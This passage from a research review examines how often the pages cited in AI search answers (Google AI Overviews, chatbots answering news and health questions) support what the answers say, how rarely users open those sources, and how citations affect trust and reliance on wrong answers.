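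The true rate could also be higher than 11%. Two people checked 100 of the judge's verdicts, 20 of each kind, and agreed with 98. They confirmed all 60 unfavourable verdicts, but found one "clear" and one "vague" verdict too generous. A sample of 20 is too small to show how many of the 82,933 "clear" verdicts were correct. The model that extracted the claims also missed about a sixth of the facts in a sample of overviews, and nobody checked whether the cited pages supported the missed facts.

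Political overviews were rare, but the cited pages supported 93.7% of their claims, which was better than average. Health overviews had the highest rate, at 94.8%, although Google produced only 74 of them.

### AI Overviews on health questions

In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) report a much worse result for health. In mid-September, they sent Google 3,611 questions from HealthBench, a set of realistic health conversations that OpenAI published for testing AI models. Google returned an overview for 96.4% of them. In one question, a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head. The overview told the parent to keep the child awake, but none of the pages it cited for this gave that instruction.

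The overviews contained 24,060 statements, each a paragraph or a bullet point. About half (12,175) had a citation the researchers could check. Another 20.8% were factual statements with no citation. The rest were headings, conversational remarks, or statements the researchers could not settle because they could not read all the cited pages.

They checked the statements with HallOumi, an open classifier designed for this task. It found support for 47.1% of the statements it could check, but it was too strict. Two people judged a sample of 100 statements and considered 67 supported, but HallOumi classified only 51 of those as supported (76.1%). It wrongly classified three of the other 33 as supported (9.1%).

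These error rates make it possible to correct the total. If *t* is the true share of supported statements, HallOumi should approve 76.1% of those statements and 9.1% of the others:

0.471 = 0.761*t* + 0.091(1 − *t*)

Solving for *t*, the share of cited statements that are supported, gives 0.380/0.670, or 56.7%, which leaves 43.3% unsupported. Because the correction depends on only 100 human judgments, the 95% confidence interval for *t* is wide, from 45.3% to 68.6%.

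The share of supported statements is lower if those without a link count as unsupported. Only about 40% of the factual statements that the researchers could assess had a link that supported them.

Citations were also missing more often when a bad answer could do more harm. Overall, 9.4% of the overviews cited nothing, but the rate was 6.4% for low-risk questions and 17.6% for high-risk ones, which included possible emergencies. Part of the reason is that overviews without citations tended to answer longer questions. Among single questions of up to 44 words, which are closer to ordinary searches, the rates were 4.3% for low risk and 7.5% for high risk, a gap of three percentage points instead of 11.

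### Why 11% and 43% can both be right

The two audits used different questions and different rules for what counts as support.

| | Xu and colleagues | Agnoli and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | Trending searches, half of them about sports | Health questions with a median length of 31 words |
| Unit | Single factual claim | Paragraph or bullet point |
| Advice to the reader | Left out | Included |
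| Pages that can support it | Any page the overview cites | Only pages linked to that statement |
| Unreadable pages | Claim may count as unsupported | Statement set aside unless another page supports it |
| Unsupported | 11.0% | 43.3% (likely range 31% to 55%) |

The rule about which pages can count as support probably explains much of the difference. Suppose an overview about the invented Alder County says that new voters need proof of address. It links this statement to a page of opening hours, but another sentence in the overview links to the county's list of required documents. Xu and colleagues would count the statement as supported because one of the overview's sources contains it. Agnoli and colleagues would not, because the page linked beside the statement lists only opening hours.

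The 11% figure is therefore the better guide to how often Google's summaries depart from their sources as a whole. The 43% figure is closer to how often a user who follows a link won't find the statement there, at least for health questions.

Xu and colleagues told their model to leave out advice and instructions, so "keep the child awake" would not have counted as a claim. Much of a typical health answer consists of such instructions, which may be one reason health did so well in their audit.

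Agnoli and colleagues suggest that their harder questions lowered the rate of support, but their data provide only modest evidence for this. Before the correction, HallOumi classified 52.2% of statements as supported in answers to the least complex questions and 46.3% in answers to the most complex. The figure for short single questions was 49.9%, though even these may be harder than asking who won an Oscar. In an evaluation that the New York Times reported in April, the same classifier rated 67% of statements as supported. The classifier's strictness therefore can't explain the whole gap between the audits, though that evaluation may have differed in other ways.

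### Single statements and whole answers

Failure rates also depend on whether researchers count statements or answers. SourceCheckup, an automated method that Wu and colleagues published in *Nature Communications* in 2025, checks medical answers against the sources they cite. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) cites it for the finding that 30% to 50% of statements may lack adequate support, but Xu and colleagues report its results as a range of 50% to 90%.

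The higher range is for whole answers, which fail if one statement lacks full support. An answer with ten statements has ten chances to fail, so the failure rate is normally much higher for answers than for statements. In Xu and colleagues' data, 11% of claims were unsupported, but 58% of overviews contained at least one unsupported claim.

A user deciding whether to trust a whole answer needs the rate for answers, while the rate for statements is more relevant to someone checking a single dosage or deadline. SourceCheckup tested older models, so neither of its ranges is a good estimate for a current chatbot.

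### Sources in news answers

In the best-known test of how chatbots cite the news, from March 2025, researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism took ten articles from each of 20 publishers. They gave eight AI search tools an excerpt from each article and asked for the article's headline, publisher, date and web address. The researchers chose excerpts that led to the original article within the first three results of an ordinary Google search, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*.

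The chatbots answered more than 60% of the 1,600 queries incorrectly, Fortune (2025) reported. GovTech reported error rates of 37% for Perplexity, 67% for ChatGPT Search and 94% for Grok 3. Some chatbots made up links or cited copies of an article on other sites. A licensing deal with a publisher did not guarantee that a chatbot would cite that publisher correctly.

This test is now mainly of historical interest. It also reversed the usual task by giving the tools a text and asking them to find its source. A tool that failed to identify an article might still cite a suitable page when answering a question about the news.

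The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, ran a larger study of answers to ordinary news questions. Staff from 22 public broadcasters evaluated more than 3,000 answers in June and July 2025, according to the BBC/EBU toolkit. The EBU (2025) reported that sourcing was the most common serious problem, affecting 31% of answers, while 20% had major problems with accuracy. At least one significant issue appeared in 45% of all answers and in 76% of Gemini's, the worst result, largely because of problems with sourcing.

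The 31% is not directly comparable with either audit of AI Overviews because it is a share of answers rather than claims. If every answer contained ten attributions, each with an independent 4% chance of a serious problem, about a third of answers would have at least one. The 31% also includes answers that should have named a source but didn't.

Journalists can notice errors an automated judge might miss, such as a quotation that misrepresents its speaker. But public broadcasters have a stake in the result, since they compete with chatbots for audiences and are pressing governments to regulate AI companies more strictly.

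The broadcasters hoped to repeat the research regularly, according to DW's *News Integrity in AI Assistants*. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still gave the October 2025 figures, so the broadcasters had probably not published a new round by July 2026.

Suzgun and colleagues studied news answers in February 2026, but they measured accuracy rather than whether cited pages supported the answers. Over two weeks, they asked six models with web search 2,100 multiple-choice questions in six languages, based on same-day BBC reporting. Four of the models answered more than 90% correctly. In a one-day comparison, accuracy was about 16 points lower when the models answered without a list of options.

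Most errors began with the search. In 38.8% of the errors, the model failed to find enough relevant material, and in 32.7% it used a page on the right topic that gave different details. It misread a correct source in only 3.3%.

In one such case, a BBC article in Hindi said that Indians made up 7% of the world's merchant sailors, but models answered from English pages that gave a figure of 10% to 12%. A link to one of these pages would fully support the answer, even though the answer didn't match the article the question was based on. The English figure may be correct for a different period or definition, but a user who saw only the link would have no reason to suspect that another figure existed.

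### A good link and a correct answer

Agnoli and colleagues also tested whether overviews with better support gave better medical information. For each question, HealthBench includes a physician-written list of what a good answer should contain and avoid. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 graded the overviews against these lists, and they earned 54.2% of the available points for accuracy and 21.6% for completeness.

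On questions about possible emergencies, 94.9% of overviews referred the user to care with the right urgency. But when physicians had listed a specific inaccurate or potentially harmful claim to avoid, 22.2% of overviews included such a claim. One listed claim was that a patient should have blood levels of a drug checked every two weeks, when the drug could become toxic within days.

Citation quality barely predicted these scores. Overviews without citations scored 40.4% for accuracy and completeness combined, and those with citations scored 39.2%. The relationships in other comparisons were also weak.

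| Comparison | Correlation | Study |
|---|---:|---|
| Credibility of the cited sites and support for the claims | 0.05 | Xu and colleagues |
| Support for the statements and quality of the medical answer | 0.01 | Agnoli and colleagues |
| Cited pages' JAMA score and quality of the medical answer | −0.05 | Agnoli and colleagues |
| Cited pages' HONcode score and quality of the medical answer | 0.10 | Agnoli and colleagues |
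| How often a model cites sources and its accuracy on news | 0.31 | Suzgun and colleagues |

The HONcode score, based on an older certification scheme for health websites, covers credentials and whether a page is presented as a supplement to seeing a doctor. Neither it nor the JAMA benchmarks measure whether the medical advice is right, so these weak correlations aren't very surprising.

The last correlation in the table looks larger, but it is based on only six models, so it would have to be almost 0.9 to be statistically significant. GPT-5 cited a source in 97.8% of its answers and got 85.0% right, while Gemini 3 Pro cited one in 84.7% and got 93.7% right.

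The near-zero correlation between support and medical quality was measured across whole overviews, so it doesn't show whether supported statements are more likely to be true than unsupported ones. Missing content accounted for 89% of the points that overviews lost on accuracy, and an overview can match its sources perfectly while omitting an essential warning. HallOumi's mistakes would also have hidden part of any real relationship. Among short questions, the correlation was slightly higher, at 0.06.

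Whether the cited page supports an answer is probably only weakly linked to whether the answer is accurate, because models can cite pages they didn't use and the cited pages can be wrong. In the Brennan Center's test, for example, the chatbots rejected every conspiracy theory but often gave bad citations.

Searching the web and citing it can also affect accuracy very differently. When Suzgun and colleagues turned off web search, the models' accuracy on news fell from 89–97% to 51–61%. The medical overviews without citations did as well as those with them. A model probably depends on search results much more for news than for medicine, because its training data includes medical textbooks but not yesterday's news. The overviews without citations may also have drawn on pages that Google didn't list.

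A user who sees a registration deadline with a link to an election office can't assume the deadline is right without opening the page. This is true even when the link is to a respected site, because overviews that cited more credible sites were hardly any more accurate in reporting the content of those sites.

Checking links is less helpful for finding omissions. If an overview leaves out the warning that a drug can become toxic within days, nothing in the overview prompts the user to look for it. She may see the warning if she reads the whole cited page, but not if she only checks the page for the claim the overview attributed to it.

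### Whether newer models do better

Newer models are more accurate on the news. On RealTimeQA, a weekly news quiz for AI systems, the best score rose from around 60% in 2022 to the low 80s by 2024. The best model in Suzgun and colleagues' test scored 95.6%. The tests differ, but the newer one covered same-day events and included five languages besides English. In that newer test, GPT-5 also scored 16 points higher than GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller OpenAI model.

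There is much less evidence that chatbots' citations have improved. The EBU reported "some improvements" between the BBC's first test, published in early 2025, and the larger study that summer. Both tests are now old, and their headline figures combine sourcing and accuracy problems.

Support rates from these audits can't be compared to establish a trend, because the questions, products and rules all differ. In 2023, Liu and colleagues found that citations fully supported about half of the sentences written by the AI search engines of the time. Compared with that figure, the 89% support rate in Xu and colleagues' audit would suggest great progress, but the roughly 40% for factual statements in health overviews would suggest a decline.

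A fair test would ask successive models the same questions, use the same judge, and apply the same rule about which pages count. Both 2026 teams have published their code and data, so other researchers could repeat either audit. They would need many questions because AI Overviews change so much from day to day. In Xu and colleagues' data, when the same search produced an overview on two different dates, the two cited exactly the same set of pages only 0.24% of the time.

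## How often people open the sources

A link protects a user from a wrong answer only if she opens it or looks for the same information somewhere else. Researchers have used browsing records, surveys and observed tasks to measure how often this happens. Browsing records show which page a person visited next, but not why. Researchers can ask for reasons in a survey, but people are poor judges of their own habits. In an observed task, the researcher knows whether the chatbot was right, but the participants know someone is watching and have little to lose from a mistake.

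### Clicks inside Google's AI summaries

The best-known figures come from Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025). Pew tracked the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. They made 68,879 different Google searches, of which 18% produced an AI Overview. They clicked a source cited in the overview on only 1% of visits to those pages. They clicked an ordinary result on 8% of those visits, compared with 15% of visits to pages without an overview. They ended their browsing session after 26% of visits to pages with an overview, compared with 16% of visits to pages without one.

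Overviews appear more often for long searches and questions, which might lead to fewer clicks even without an overview. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) analysed the same records in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, adjusting for the length and form of each search and for differences between users. The gaps in clicks remained, but the study can't prove that the overviews caused them.

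The 1% figure is probably too low. Pew reran its panel's searches in April rather than seeing the original results pages, and it counted a click on a citation only if the next page visited was one of the first three sources in the April overview. Xu and colleagues found a year later that the sources in overviews change constantly. If a user clicked a source that had disappeared by April, Pew would have recorded a click on an ordinary result or a departure to another site.

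### What happens without the overview

A randomised experiment avoids both problems. Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, recruited 1,065 Americans who used Chrome on a desktop computer and had them install a browser extension for two weeks. For one group, the extension removed every AI Overview and moved the other results up to fill the space. A control group saw Google as usual. Over 95% of the group without AI Overviews either noticed no change or weren't sure.

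When a search triggered an overview, the control group clicked through to outside websites an average of 0.38 times, compared with 0.61 for the group without overviews. The overviews cut these clicks by 38% and raised the share of searches without any such click from 54% to 72%, an increase of a third. The two groups behaved almost identically on searches that would not have produced an overview, which is good evidence that the overviews caused the difference. In a revised version of the paper, which PPC Land dates to June 2026, the drop in clicks is 39.8% and the increase in the share of searches without one is 34.5%.

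Nearly all of the effect came from searches with the overview at the top of the page. When it appeared lower down, clicks did not change. However, Google chooses the position, so the two groups of searches may have differed in other ways.

In a later article, Agarwal and Sen reported that links inside the overviews drew about 8% of all clicks. That is roughly three clicks per 100 overviews if they counted only searches with an overview, and up to ten if they counted all searches. Both figures are higher than Pew's, but still low.

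Out of 100 searches that trigger a Google overview, about 18 more end without the user opening any outside page than if no overview were shown. More users therefore rely on Google's wording alone. The drop in clicks doesn't mean that people have stopped verifying things, because many of the lost clicks were not checks. Without an overview, users often have to open a page to get an answer at all.

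The experiment also had a third group, whose searches all went to AI Mode. Their searches led to 0.36 outside clicks on average, compared with 0.52 for the control group across all its searches. Many people in the AI Mode group dropped out or found ways around the extension, so Agarwal and Sen treat the result as exploratory.

### Visits from ChatGPT

*AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (Shi, Gu and Zhu, 2026) has the largest set of records for ChatGPT, drawn from American households' desktop browsing from October 2024 to July 2025. A visit to an outside website accompanied 5.4% of ChatGPT sessions, compared with 31.1% of Google queries. Over the ten months, 74.4% of the households that used ChatGPT had no recorded visit from it to another site, compared with 9.6% for Google.

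The comparison may understate ChatGPT users' interest in sources. Someone who asks for help with a cover letter has no source to open, and Shi and colleagues could not see the prompts. ChatGPT's search feature was also new, and people without an account got it only in February 2025. If a quarter of the sessions had included a web search, and all the visits had come from those, the rate among them would have been about 22%. But some of the visits were probably to tools or shops that ChatGPT had recommended, rather than to check an answer.

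| Study | Comparison | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, March 2025 | 15% of visits to results pages without an overview led to a click on a result | 8% led to a click on a result and 1% to a click on a cited source |
| Agarwal and Sen, early 2026 | 46% of searches with the overview hidden led to an outside click | 28% with the overview shown |
| Shi and colleagues, 2024–25 | 31.1% of Google queries led to an outside visit | 5.4% of ChatGPT sessions |

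Estimates of how often people click in ordinary search (middle column) range from 15% to 46%, partly because the studies used different methods. Pew looked only at the next page, while Agarwal and Sen logged every click and recruited active desktop users. The gap between the two columns within each study is more reliable than any single percentage.

Google searches as a whole also lead to few clicks. UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks* cites an estimate by the research firm SparkToro that up to 68% of American Google searches in early 2026 ended without a visit to an outside website.

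### What people say they do

People say they click on sources more often than the records show. *Unreliable AI answers are ‘good enough’ for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) reports a British survey that Ipsos conducted for the Association of Online Publishers (AOP). In it, 26% of ChatGPT users said they would click at least one media link in a response, compared with 34% for a Google search with an AI Overview and 37% for AI Mode.

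These answers describe intentions, which can differ greatly from behaviour. Users said they were most likely to click in AI Mode, but in Agarwal and Sen's experiment the AI Mode group clicked least. The two studies covered different people in different countries, and the experiment's participants did not choose to use AI Mode. Even so, recorded clicks are stronger evidence of behaviour than survey answers about hypothetical clicks.

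The publishers who commissioned the survey lose money when readers stay inside a chatbot, and Reeves presents the results as part of their case, which is a reason for caution about his choice of figures and his explanations. The publishers' interest probably didn't inflate the 26% figure, because a lower one would have suited them better.

The survey is more useful for comparing groups of users. About a fifth of people aged 25 to 35 said they would definitely need to click a news link, compared with 15% of those aged 18 to 24 and 8% of those aged 55 and over. This fits the field experiment, in which overviews reduced clicks more among people older than 37. Habit may also matter, since around a quarter of people who used AI Mode about once a month said they would stop after getting an answer, compared with almost 40% of daily users. Daily use might make people complacent, or people who are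 easily satisfied with AI answers might be more likely to use it daily.

A question about links doesn't count people who check in other ways. For example, some people in the Reuters Institute's survey asked the chatbot itself how reliable a source was, which a log of clicks wouldn't record either.

### Watching people check

Ouyang and Narechania asked 12 undergraduates to use nine chatbots and judge whether each answer was accurate. The instructions did not mention references, and the students rarely used the links. The rates were highest for ChatGPT, where students hovered over about 22% of the links and clicked about 12%. They were satisfied with most of the answers, including those from chatbots with poorer references. Twelve students are too few to rank the chatbots, and cursor movements don't capture everything a person reads. But being asked to judge accuracy should have made the students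 click more than usual, so everyday click rates are probably even lower.

A larger experiment also tracked checking outside the chatbot. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions, each with a chatbot's answer already on the screen. One question asked which animals other than primates first recognised themselves in a mirror. Participants saw either the correct answer, bottlenose dolphins, or a wrong one, Asian elephants. Each participant saw three right answers and three wrong ones, all with working links. A button beside the chatbot opened a Google search for the question, and a browser extension recorded the pages people visited.

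Most participants checked either every answer or none. For all six questions, 82 people opened at least one page that wasn't an AI product, while 63 never did and 54 did for some questions. Yazan and colleagues conclude that checking depends mainly on the person, and their statistical model supports this. Which question people were answering made almost no difference, and they were no more likely to look elsewhere when the chatbot was wrong than when it was right.

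This is good evidence that people behave consistently within one session, but weaker evidence of a lifelong habit. All six questions were trivia, and a correct answer earned ten pence. Someone who ignored the search button on the elephant question might well use it to check a drug dosage. When asked how they had decided whether to trust the chatbot, 115 participants described checking under certain conditions and only 33 said they always checked. The sample was also unusual, since most people who began the survey left when they learned they had to install tracking software.

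People who trusted chatbots more were much less likely to open outside pages. Yazan and colleagues treat this trust as a cause of not checking, but they measured it after the task. Checking could also have lowered trust, because people who checked might have discovered that the chatbot was wrong half the time.

Only 1% of the non-AI pages people opened came from links the chatbot supplied. Participants who wanted to check an answer almost always used a search engine. The experiment may exaggerate this preference, because the search button made searching easy and the results page it opened apparently counted as a check. Even so, the experiment shows that someone can ignore every citation and still verify the answer.

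The researchers also gave half of the participants a neutral chatbot and half a warm one, which used emojis and began with "Amazing question!" Warmth had no detectable effect on whether people checked, but it roughly doubled the odds that they agreed with the chatbot when it was wrong. Yazan and colleagues emphasise that the effect was significant only for wrong answers. However, the estimate for right answers was nearly as large and just missed significance, so warmth may make people agree more whether the chatbot is right or wrong.

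### What prompts a check

Interviews are better than click counts at showing why people check sources. For *Where Information Comes From*, the Center for News, Technology & Innovation (CNTI) interviewed people in the United States and India who used chatbots at least weekly and followed the news. Participants shared their screens and talked through what they were doing. CNTI gives no percentages because the interviews can't show how common each behaviour is.

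People checked answers when being wrong could have serious consequences. For example, interviewees who asked about legal rights or procedures confirmed the answer on a government or law firm website. People also checked when an answer contradicted what they already believed, and made less effort when it felt right.

Many interviewees took links as proof that an answer was accurate and assumed that it matched the linked pages. One American said there was no need to check because "you can always double check if you want to". The most common way to check was to compare the answers of two chatbots. This can expose a random error, but both chatbots may have learned the same outdated rule or found the same bad page. Some interviewees told the chatbot to use only "verified" sources, which leaves the chatbot to decide what counts as verified.

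Professional researchers behave in much the same way. Visani Scozzi, Makri and Madhyastha (2026), in *Although Powerful, it's not Infallible*, watched 16 academics use chatbots for tasks from their own work. Several put off checking information until they needed it for a paper or thesis. One noticed that the chatbot had named the wrong AI model but ignored the error because it did not affect what she wanted to know. She checked where the data in the same paper came from, since that was central to her project.

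Knowing the subject helped the academics notice errors. One became suspicious when a summary did not sound like the people who wrote the paper, and others when the chatbot credited a claim to the wrong person. On unfamiliar subjects, some became more careful, but one admitted to accepting whatever sounded plausible. A successful check could also make a person less careful. After confirming one quotation, a researcher accepted the next two without looking them up, even though the same chatbot had given her inaccurate quotations before.

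### Making the sources easier to see

If people skip sources because opening them is a nuisance, a better layout should help. *Seeing to Think* (He and Liu, 2026) tested this with 372 Americans, who each wrote a short argumentative essay with the help of a chatbot. They had to exchange at least four messages with it and cite at least four sources. Each person used one of four layouts, which all showed the same details for a source (its title, website and a short extract) on a small card but put the cards in different places.

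| Layout | Times the cursor rested on a card | Source pages opened | Total reading time |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Collapsed list, which the user has to open | 5.5 | 4.5 | 69 seconds |
| Card that appears when the user hovers over a citation | 6.2 | 1.2 | 23 seconds |
| Cards in a footer below each answer | 26.0 | 2.2 | 41 seconds |
| Cards in a sidebar beside the text | 33.1 | 2.6 | 52 seconds |

The figures are averages for the whole task, which took about five rounds of conversation. The sidebar and footer greatly increased hovering, but some of that increase is accidental, because the cursor will sometimes pass over cards that are always on the screen.

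People opened fewer than one full page per round in every layout, although the chatbot showed about 26 citations over the conversation. He and Liu call this behaviour "content skimming". The task probably encouraged it, because participants had to cite sources but didn't have to verify them. They could drag a card straight into the essay, and the title and extract gave them enough information to do so. The collapsed list, which hid these details, led people to open the most pages, nearly four times as many as the hover cards. People may therefore read a good preview instead of opening the page.

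That helps if the extract contains the statement in question, but a title alone can mislead. Several of the academics whom Visani Scozzi and colleagues observed found sources that looked relevant from their titles or descriptions, and learned only by opening them that they did not support what the chatbot had implied.

He and Liu also had a language model score the essays for critical thinking. The sidebar group scored lower than the collapsed-list group when the chatbot had shown few citations but, judging by the published estimates, higher once it had shown about 18. But the number of citations was not assigned at random. People who asked more questions saw more citations, and they may also have been more careful writers.

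### Whether a low click rate is a failure

A low click rate may reflect good judgment, because nobody has time to verify everything. Suppose a user asks a chatbot 100 questions in a month, five of them about her medication or her right to vote. If she opens the sources only for those five, her click rate is 5%, but she has checked every answer that could seriously hurt her. The academics who waited to check a fact until they were putting it in their own work were sensible for the same reason.

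The same 5% would result if one user in twenty opened every link and the other nineteen never opened any. Yazan and colleagues' participants fit this second pattern more closely, at least for trivia. The browsing records don't show which pattern is more common, because Shi and colleagues couldn't see the prompts and Pew sorted searches by length and grammar, not by what was at stake. A company with access to the conversations could compare click rates for questions about voting deadlines with those for questions about films.

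Selective checking also requires users to choose the right answers to check. High stakes are a good reason to check an answer, provided the user recognises them, but disagreement with her own beliefs is a much poorer one. If a chatbot wrongly says that voter registration has closed in the invented Alder County, a voter who thinks she can still register will probably check, while one who already assumes she is too late will accept the answer and stay at home. Users miss false claims that suit their politics for the same reason.

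Even users who try to check sources when the stakes are high may find none to open. In Agnoli and colleagues' audit, health overviews lacked citations more often for high-risk questions.

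## What citations do to trust and accuracy

A link can affect what people believe even if they don't open it, because it makes an answer look researched. Most people don't open links, so this effect reaches far more readers than the linked page does.

A safeguard against misinformation should help users tell right answers from wrong ones, so that they trust the chatbot more when it is correct and less when it is wrong. A rise in average trust does not show that users have become better at telling the difference.

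Suppose a chatbot answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. Without links, a user accepts 70% of the right answers and 50% of the wrong ones, or 56 right and 10 wrong. Links might raise both rates by ten points, so that she accepts 64 right answers and 12 wrong ones. Or they might raise the first rate to 85% and lower the second to 40%, so that she accepts 68 right answers and 8 wrong ones. She accepts 76 answers either way, but only in the second case has she become better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The first outcome may still be better than having no links for recipes, where eight more right answers could outweigh two more wrong ones, but it would be worse for drug doses.

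An experiment can distinguish the two outcomes only if it compares how people treat right and wrong answers. Two of the main experiments on links and trust did not make this comparison.

### Trust in answers with bad links

Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, had 4,927 Americans rate answers to nine queries in March and April 2024. Five queries were policy debates, such as whether gun control reduces crime. The other four concerned inflation, jobs replaced by AI, adult vaccines and climate change. Li and Aral took the answers from Google's AI Overviews, then still an experimental feature, and gave every group the same text.

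A group of 785 people saw the answers with links, and a comparison group of 814 saw them without. Participants used seven-point scales to rate how accurate, believable, biased, complete and trustworthy each answer was. Li and Aral averaged these ratings into a trust score. They also asked participants whether they would share the answer with an interested friend.

Links raised trust by 0.091 points and willingness to share by 0.121 points, both small effects. A test that repeatedly reshuffled people among the groups found that effects this large would arise by chance about 3% and 4% of the time, respectively, so the evidence for them is moderate.

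Li and Aral's better-known result is that bad links made no statistically significant difference to trust or willingness to share. For seven of the nine queries, they prepared a second version with one bad link, and each participant saw that version for three of the seven, chosen at random. Five of the bad links were broken and two led to irrelevant pages. With a bad link, trust was 0.021 points lower and willingness to share was 0.008 points lower. Participants with links also spent about six seconds longer on each answer, but Li and Aral found no sign that they noticed the bad ones.

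They conclude that links give AI search a "veneer of rigor" that creates trust even when the links are worthless. Their data support a somewhat weaker claim. Only one of the links in each answer was bad, and the margin of error includes a possible loss of about 0.05 points, half of what the links had gained. More importantly, replacing a link did not make the answer false, so someone who trusts a true statement with a dead link beside it has not been misled about the subject.

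Two of Google's nine answers contained errors. The one on fighting inflation suggested raising government spending and cutting taxes, which are ways to fight deflation, and it cited an article called "7 Ways Governments Fight Deflation". Links significantly raised trust in this answer but had no significant effect on trust in the other, which was about vaccines. Two answers are too few for a general conclusion, but the inflation answer is a clear case of links increasing trust when they should have reduced it.

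*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) tested how citations, including irrelevant ones, affect trust. The researchers invited 303 people to ask ten questions each on any subject, and GPT-4 answered in up to three sentences. Participants saw no citations, one or five. Some got pages that a Google search had found for the answer, while others got random pages from earlier participants' questions. They then rated their trust from 1 to 10.

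Ding and colleagues found that participants trusted answers with citations more than answers without them, even when the citations were random. Five citations raised trust no more than one did. But participants trusted answers with random citations less than answers with relevant ones, so they were not completely indifferent to quality. This is compatible with Li and Aral's result. Ding and colleagues replaced every citation, and participants could see a page's address by resting the cursor on its number, so the random citations were much harder to miss than one odd link among several good ones would be.

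Ding and colleagues counted resting the cursor on a citation as checking it. Participants checked citations in 193 of the 1,976 answers that had them (9.8%), and they trusted those answers less. This is only a correlation, because participants chose what to check. An irrelevant address may have made them doubt the answer, or they may have looked at the address because they already doubted the answer. Ding and colleagues had predicted that doubt would lead to checking, drawing on the philosopher Annette Baier's idea that trusting people means not monitoring them. To find out whether checking itself lowers trust, a researcher would have to randomly assign half of the participants to check citations.

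### Sources and reliance on wrong answers

The main evidence that citations help comes from an experiment that measured overreliance, which means accepting a chatbot's wrong answers. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 Americans eight factual questions each, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. An invented chatbot called Theta answered half of them wrongly. Some answers came with a paragraph of explanation, some with three links, some with both and some with neither. Participants could open the links but were told not to search the web themselves.

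| What came with Theta's answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | Difference |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | +5.2 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | +3.0 |

Sources reduced agreement with wrong answers by 10 points when there was no explanation and by about 6 points when there was one, and they slightly increased agreement with right answers. Explanations increased agreement with both right and wrong answers, so they made people more trusting without making them more careful.

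In the first row, people agreed with Theta more often when it was wrong. Kim and colleagues had deliberately chosen questions that fewer than half of a pilot group could answer, so the wrong answers tended to sound more plausible. This choice also led to poor overall scores, given that random guessing would have scored about 50%. Participants answered 52.6% of the questions correctly with sources alone, compared with 44.5% with neither sources nor an explanation.

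Sources had a less encouraging effect on participants' confidence in their own answers than on their accuracy. When Theta was wrong and gave no explanation, sources raised average confidence from 4.92 to 5.43 on a seven-point scale, although two-thirds of the participants who saw them still answered incorrectly. Confidence rose more when Theta was right, from 4.55 to 5.50. If Kim and colleagues had measured only confidence, they could have missed the drop in overreliance.

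Participants opened at least one source in about a quarter of the cases where they could. When Theta was wrong, those who opened a source answered correctly only 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who did not. People who open sources may be more careful in other ways, so opening sources may account for only part of this difference.

Some of the benefit appeared even when participants did not click the sources. When Theta was wrong, participants who were given no sources answered correctly 19.5% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had sources but did not click them. The addresses alone may have given some people a hint or made them think harder, but the experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

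Kim and colleagues got their sources from Perplexity and found that all were real and relevant and that they tended to be accurate. These were favourable conditions, because a participant who opened a source had a fair chance of finding the error. Readers have no such chance when a chatbot takes a false claim from a bad page and then links to that page.

The design may also have hidden part of the benefit, because every participant saw some answers with sources and some without. Twenty-nine of them wrote that they had rejected answers because the sources were missing. That suspicion should have reduced agreement with wrong answers that had no sources, making the sources look less useful than they were. It should also have reduced agreement with right answers that had no sources, which would have exaggerated the benefit for those answers.

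In an earlier study, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people use ChatGPT. One asked how many grains of rice would be on the last square of a Go board if the number doubled on each square. ChatGPT used the wrong board size, and the participant accepted its answer until they saw the mistake from a source. In 4 of the 30 cases where participants checked sources, they still gave ChatGPT's wrong answer.

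Readers can also spot some errors from the answer alone. In the main experiment, Theta's wrong answer about Brazil said that more than two-thirds of South Americans live there, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Participants agreed with 69.7% of the wrong answers whose explanations contradicted themselves, compared with 83.3% of those with consistent explanations. That gap is larger than the effect of adding sources, and participants could notice the contradictions without opening a source. However, only three of the twelve wrong explanations contradicted themselves, and those questions may have differed in other ways.

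Yazan and colleagues' 2026 experiment also measured accuracy, but every answer included working links, so it cannot show what the links contributed. It does show how checking can fail. Participants who visited more ordinary web pages were no more accurate, even when the chatbot was wrong. The researchers chose questions on which sources conflict. One question was which South American country has the most plant species after Brazil, and the chatbot wrongly answered Venezuela. Recent statistics point to Colombia, but a Wikipedia list ranked Venezuela higher, so a careful reader could have found support for the wrong answer.

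People who consulted other AI tools scored better, but a given person did no better on the questions where she consulted them more than usual. The advantage probably comes from differences between people who use several AI tools and those who don't, rather than from consulting a second chatbot on a particular question.

### Source icons with nothing to open

Users say they want help judging answers. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,000 American adults who used AI at least monthly. Nearly 95% said they sometimes verified answers, while 39 people said they never did and 14 said they always did. Reviewing the chatbot's sources was one of the three most common methods. Four in five respondents had noticed false or inaccurate answers in the previous 30 days.

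The researchers, four of whom did the work at Meta, then tested several indicators of reliability on 5,151 people. Each participant saw a screenshot of one conversation about a houseplant, a physics problem or a blood-pressure drug, with either a right or a wrong answer. The wrong drug answer recommended a starting dose of 500 mg twice a day instead of 100 mg. Below the answer, participants saw source icons, a confidence rating, icons combined with a sentence about confidence, or nothing.

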